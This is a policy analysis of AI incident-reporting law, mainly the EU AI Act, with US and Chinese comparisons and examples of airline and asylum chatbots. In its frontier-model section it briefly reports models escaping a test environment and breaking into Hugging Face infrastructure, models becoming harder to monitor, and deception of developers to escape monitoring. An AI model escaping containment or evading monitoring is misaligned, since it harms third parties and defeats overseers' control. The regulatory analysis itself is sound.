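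Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. Under the Act's definition, which the European Commission (2025) repeats in draft guidance, a malfunction is a serious incident if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized these terms as vague.

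The draft defines "malfunction" broadly. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the term can include misclassifications, drops in accuracy and downtime. A wrong answer could therefore be a malfunction, but the provider has to report it only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The harm can also be indirect, caused through a person who relied on the system, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) discusses. For example, an official might reject an asylum claim because a high-risk system had summarised the interview wrongly.

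Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but they must report sooner if they have already established that the system probably caused the harm. The limit is ten days for a death and, according to Jones Walker, two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or an unlawful practice that harms people in several countries. The first report may be incomplete. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*.

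The practical guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* warns providers not to alter evidence in ways that could compromise a later evaluation. Preserving evidence can conflict with the need to stop wrong answers quickly, but a provider can do both by saving a full log before changing anything.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions and keep their logs for at least six months. If deployers identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

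The July amendments also changed who receives some reports. A company that develops both the model and the high-risk system built on it generally reports to the AI Office, a supervisory body within the Commission. A vendor that builds on another company's model reports to a national authority. Two vendors with nearly identical products could therefore report the same kind of failure to different authorities.

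### Why summaries give different dates

The online copy of *Article 73* at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting. Summaries elsewhere say the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The official text explains both dates.

The European Union's amending regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include the deployer's duties in Article 26. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as scoring exams or examining asylum claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, which keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

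But the postponed sections also contain Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, the reporting duty applies to no systems. The deadline for the monitoring guidance, three months before December 2027, fits this reading, but it is still an interpretation. A cautious vendor of exam-scoring software might therefore prefer to start reporting now.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption may not last long for AI products, because a vendor that replaces the underlying model every few months will struggle to argue that the design has not changed significantly.

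### Incidents involving the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers of these models must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Reporting does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. For models released before then, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

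The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5 days, a death within 10 days, and other serious harm within 15 days. They also agree to send updates until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. In addition, they agree to look for incidents in news reports and databases, and to make it easy for users and companies that build on their models to report them.

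The reporting duty had its first prominent test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, notes that OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office, but argues that future incidents may not be reportable. That is plausible because the definition of a reportable incident depends on harm, so even an alarming escape is a near miss if it damages nothing outside the test environment.

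In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter to EU leaders the same month complained that the strictest duties rest on developers' own declarations and called for officials who can check those declarations. The AI Office can ask follow-up questions about an incident it has heard of, but it is much less likely to find one that a developer missed or classified as minor.

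Article 53 of the EU AI Act may be more useful to ordinary deployers. It requires developers to give vendors that build on their models up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations, which could alert vendors to some unannounced updates. But the article does not require developers to warn vendors about a specific new fault, such as a model starting to invent grace periods, and vendors do not have to pass the documentation on to deployers such as shops.

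### The United States and China

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its "critical safety incidents" include the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control, if either causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count if it materially increases such a risk. Members of the public can also send reports to the state office that receives developers' reports.

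The Hugging Face break-in was reportable in the EU, but officials in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, did not consider it reportable. Nobody was injured, which rules out most of the grounds for reporting an incident under California's SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives large developers only 72 hours to report. Neither law covers a company that merely uses a model to answer customers. California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires safeguards for users who express suicidal thoughts, but explicitly excludes bots used only for customer service.

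Congress has not imposed a general duty to report AI incidents. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation programme and the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

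| Proposal | Main method | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations verify models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before release | A full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for some unintended actions |

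The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That could help a company whose servers a model attacks, but a passenger misinformed by an airline's assistant may not count as a third party, because the passenger is the airline's customer.

Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 interim measures apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public, including companies that access a model through a developer's programming interface. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the system and report to the authorities. An airline could fall under this rule, but it would have to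 report only illegal content, so the duty would not cover a wrong baggage fee.

### Two assistants that fall below the thresholds

Suppose an airline's assistant answers questions and processes refunds, and it wrongly tells a passenger that she cannot have a refund for a cancelled flight. The airline has no duty under Article 73 or Article 26, however many passengers the assistant misinforms, because this is not a high-risk use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as high-risk some tools that control access to essential private services, but its example is credit scoring that denies someone a loan.

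The aid group's assistant is closer to the uses on the high-risk list, which include helping public authorities examine asylum applications. But an aid group that explains the procedure to refugees is not acting for the authority or examining anyone's claim. If a ministry paid the group to use the chatbot to sort applicants by their chance of success, the same software could become high-risk.

This distinction depends on the AI system's official role, not on the harm it can do. Under the EU's asylum procedure rules, which have applied since June 2026, countries can set appeal deadlines as short as five days in some cases. A chatbot that wrongly gives the deadline as 30 days can cause someone to lose their appeal, just as a biased tool inside the ministry can.

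Even a death might go unreported. Suppose the assistant tells a political refugee to contact his embassy, and his government arrests and kills him. The aid group and its vendor have no duty to report this under Article 73 because the assistant is not high-risk. The model's developer might have a duty under Article 55, but it would first have to learn of the death and connect it with the model, and nobody is obliged to tell the developer.

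Some parts of the AI Act do apply to ordinary assistants. Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that this duty was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. Cursor's "Sam", which signed its emails like an employee, would probably violate this duty today. Providers and deployers must also support AI literacy among their staff, although the July amendments dropped the requirement to ensure a sufficient level of it. Neither the disclosure duty nor the literacy duty requires anyone to count an assistant's wrong answers.

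One amendment, Article 4a, makes monitoring easier without requiring it. It lets any provider or deployer process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect biases likely to harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. An aid organization could use such data to check whether its chatbot gives one ethnic group worse advice, if anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. The organization must protect the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

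### What consumer, privacy and liability law add

| Failure | Duty to report it | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| The airline's assistant wrongly denies a refund | None | The airline still owes the money |
| It confirms a refund that was never sent | None | The airline still owes the money |
| It shows a passenger someone else's booking | Probably, within 72 hours in the EU | The other passenger may claim damages |
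| The asylum assistant gives 30 days instead of seven | None | Possible negligence claim |
| It shows one refugee another's asylum claim | Yes, within 72 hours in the EU | The group must also warn the person exposed |

Consumer law gives good rights to a passenger misinformed by an airline. EU law prohibits companies from misleading consumers in ways likely to affect their decisions about a purchase, including whether to exercise their rights afterwards. The EU's 2004 regulation on air passengers, as adopted, also lets a passenger claim the rest of her compensation if she accepted too little because the airline misinformed her. Outside the EU, Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada on the older ground of negligent misrepresentation.

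These rights work only for people who discover the error. Suppose the assistant wrongly denies a €180 refund to 2,000 passengers and 5% of them challenge it. The airline repays €18,000 and keeps €342,000. Consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many passengers, but they first have to find out that the error affected 2,000 people. The airline's logs could show this, but no rule requires the airline to search them.

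Privacy law goes further because it does not depend on a complaint. Under the GDPR, any organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A vendor that discovers the breach must notify the deployer without undue delay. Showing a user someone else's asylum claim would easily count as high risk, but giving a user the wrong deadline would not, because no personal data have leaked.

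Breach laws also apply in places that AI laws do not cover. Rwanda requires notice within 48 hours and Kenya within 72, so a charity that runs a chatbot in either country has a reporting duty there even if neither EU nor American AI law applies. All American states have breach laws, but many cover a name only together with something like a bank account or Social Security number. A leak of a stranger's name and address might therefore be reportable in France but not in much of the United States.

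The asylum seeker can also request a copy of his conversation under the GDPR, which would help him show a court why his appeal was late. But the aid group generally has a month to answer, and in some cases much longer, so he would do better to take a screenshot.

He could also sue the aid group for negligence. Courts in some countries accept that people who give free advice can owe a duty of care, particularly if they present themselves as competent and know that someone will rely on them. He would still have to prove that the appeal might have succeeded, and he might have to do so after being deported. A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes would also weaken his case, although he might have had no other source of advice.

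The EU's new product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It will not fill this gap, because it compensates for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for a lost fare or a lost appeal on its own. It will matter more for chatbots whose advice can injure someone, for instance by giving the wrong dose of a medicine, but courts will still have to decide when bad information makes software defective.

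### UN agencies and donors

A refugee may not be able to sue if the chatbot belongs to a UN agency. A 1946 convention makes the UN immune from "every form of legal process" unless it waives its immunity. National authorities therefore can't fine UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, for a data breach or order it to hand over its logs. The convention also requires the UN to provide a way to settle private disputes, but this helps claimants little if the UN rejects their claim. In 2016 an American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity against Haitians who had sued over a cholera outbreak linked to peacekeepers, even though the UN had given them no way to settle their claims.

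UN agencies have internal rules. UNHCR's 2015 data protection policy, for example, asks staff to make their best efforts to tell people about a data breach likely to harm them. The agency itself judges whether staff did so, and a refugee with a complaint depends on the agency's own complaints channel and inspectors. Publishing failure rates and corrections would therefore matter more for UNHCR than for an organisation that courts can check.

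A UN agency's immunity does not normally extend to companies and charities that work for it. A vendor that sells chatbots in the EU keeps its duties as a provider. An independent aid organisation, such as the International Rescue Committee, must obey the law of each country where it works, even when a UN agency pays for the project. A UN agency can also use a contract to set duties for its vendor, for example to report every model change in advance and every confirmed failure within two days.

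Donors can write similar conditions into grants. They usually require recipients to report fraud and sexual exploitation, and the EU's model grant agreement also requires them to report events likely to affect or delay the project. A chatbot that gives 24 people the wrong appeal deadline does not clearly fit any of these categories, though a failure that forces the organisation to pause the whole service probably fits the last one.

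A donor could close this gap much faster than a parliament. The donor could require grant recipients to read outputs every month and keep a public record of incidents, as SAFE AI already recommends, and increase the grant to cover the cost. Without the extra money, the requirement would mainly favour large organisations that already have compliance staff. Incident reports should still go to an independent body, not to the donor.

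### Whether ordinary deployers should have to report

The best argument for a wider duty is that current laws oblige the wrong companies to report. Developers must report serious incidents, but if an airline uses a model to answer refund questions, only the airline has the records to check whether the answers are correct. The reporting thresholds also apply to each incident separately. A loss of €180 is too small to count as serious harm to property, even if the same error costs thousands of passengers a large sum in total.

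Data breach laws show that a reporting duty on ordinary companies can work. They apply to corner shops as well as banks, and lawmakers required notice without waiting for deaths. A duty that applied to every deployer would also protect conscientious ones, because an airline that publishes its assistant's failures now looks worse than a competitor that never checks for them.

The strongest argument against requiring deployers to report every confirmed failure mode is the volume of reports. If 200,000 organisations in the EU run an assistant and each confirms two failure modes a month, officials would receive 400,000 reports a month. At 20 minutes per report, they would need about 830 full-time staff just to read them. Most of the reports would concern errors that the deployer had already fixed.

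Lawmakers have also recently asked for too much. The European Union justified its July amendments partly by citing a compliance burden "heavier than expected", which it blamed on late standards and slow national authorities. A small charity facing fines might switch off its chatbot, and its users would then probably ask ChatGPT, which doesn't have the charity's local information.

A duty to report known failures may also discourage deployers from looking for them, as Stein and colleagues acknowledged about reports of misuse. Breach laws have the same problem, but stolen data often turn up for sale or in the hands of criminals, which can reveal the breach. A wrong answer about a refund may never be discovered unless the deployer looks for it.

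These objections rule out a duty to report every wrong answer, but not a narrower duty. Lawmakers could first require deployers to keep logs and check a small random sample of conversations. At three minutes each, checking 50 conversations a month would take two and a half hours. Lawmakers could then require deployers to correct any wrong answers they find with the people affected and to inform their vendor, which would help those people sooner than a report to an authority.

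Lawmakers could require deployers to report only specific outcomes to an authority, such as a missed legal deadline or the same wrong answer given to more than 1,000 people. The duty should depend on what the assistant does, not on the size of the organisation, because one wrong date from a three-person legal charity can do more harm than a hundred late deliveries from a large retailer. The smallest deployers would need help with the cost, and vendors could provide some of it by building sampling and logging into their products.
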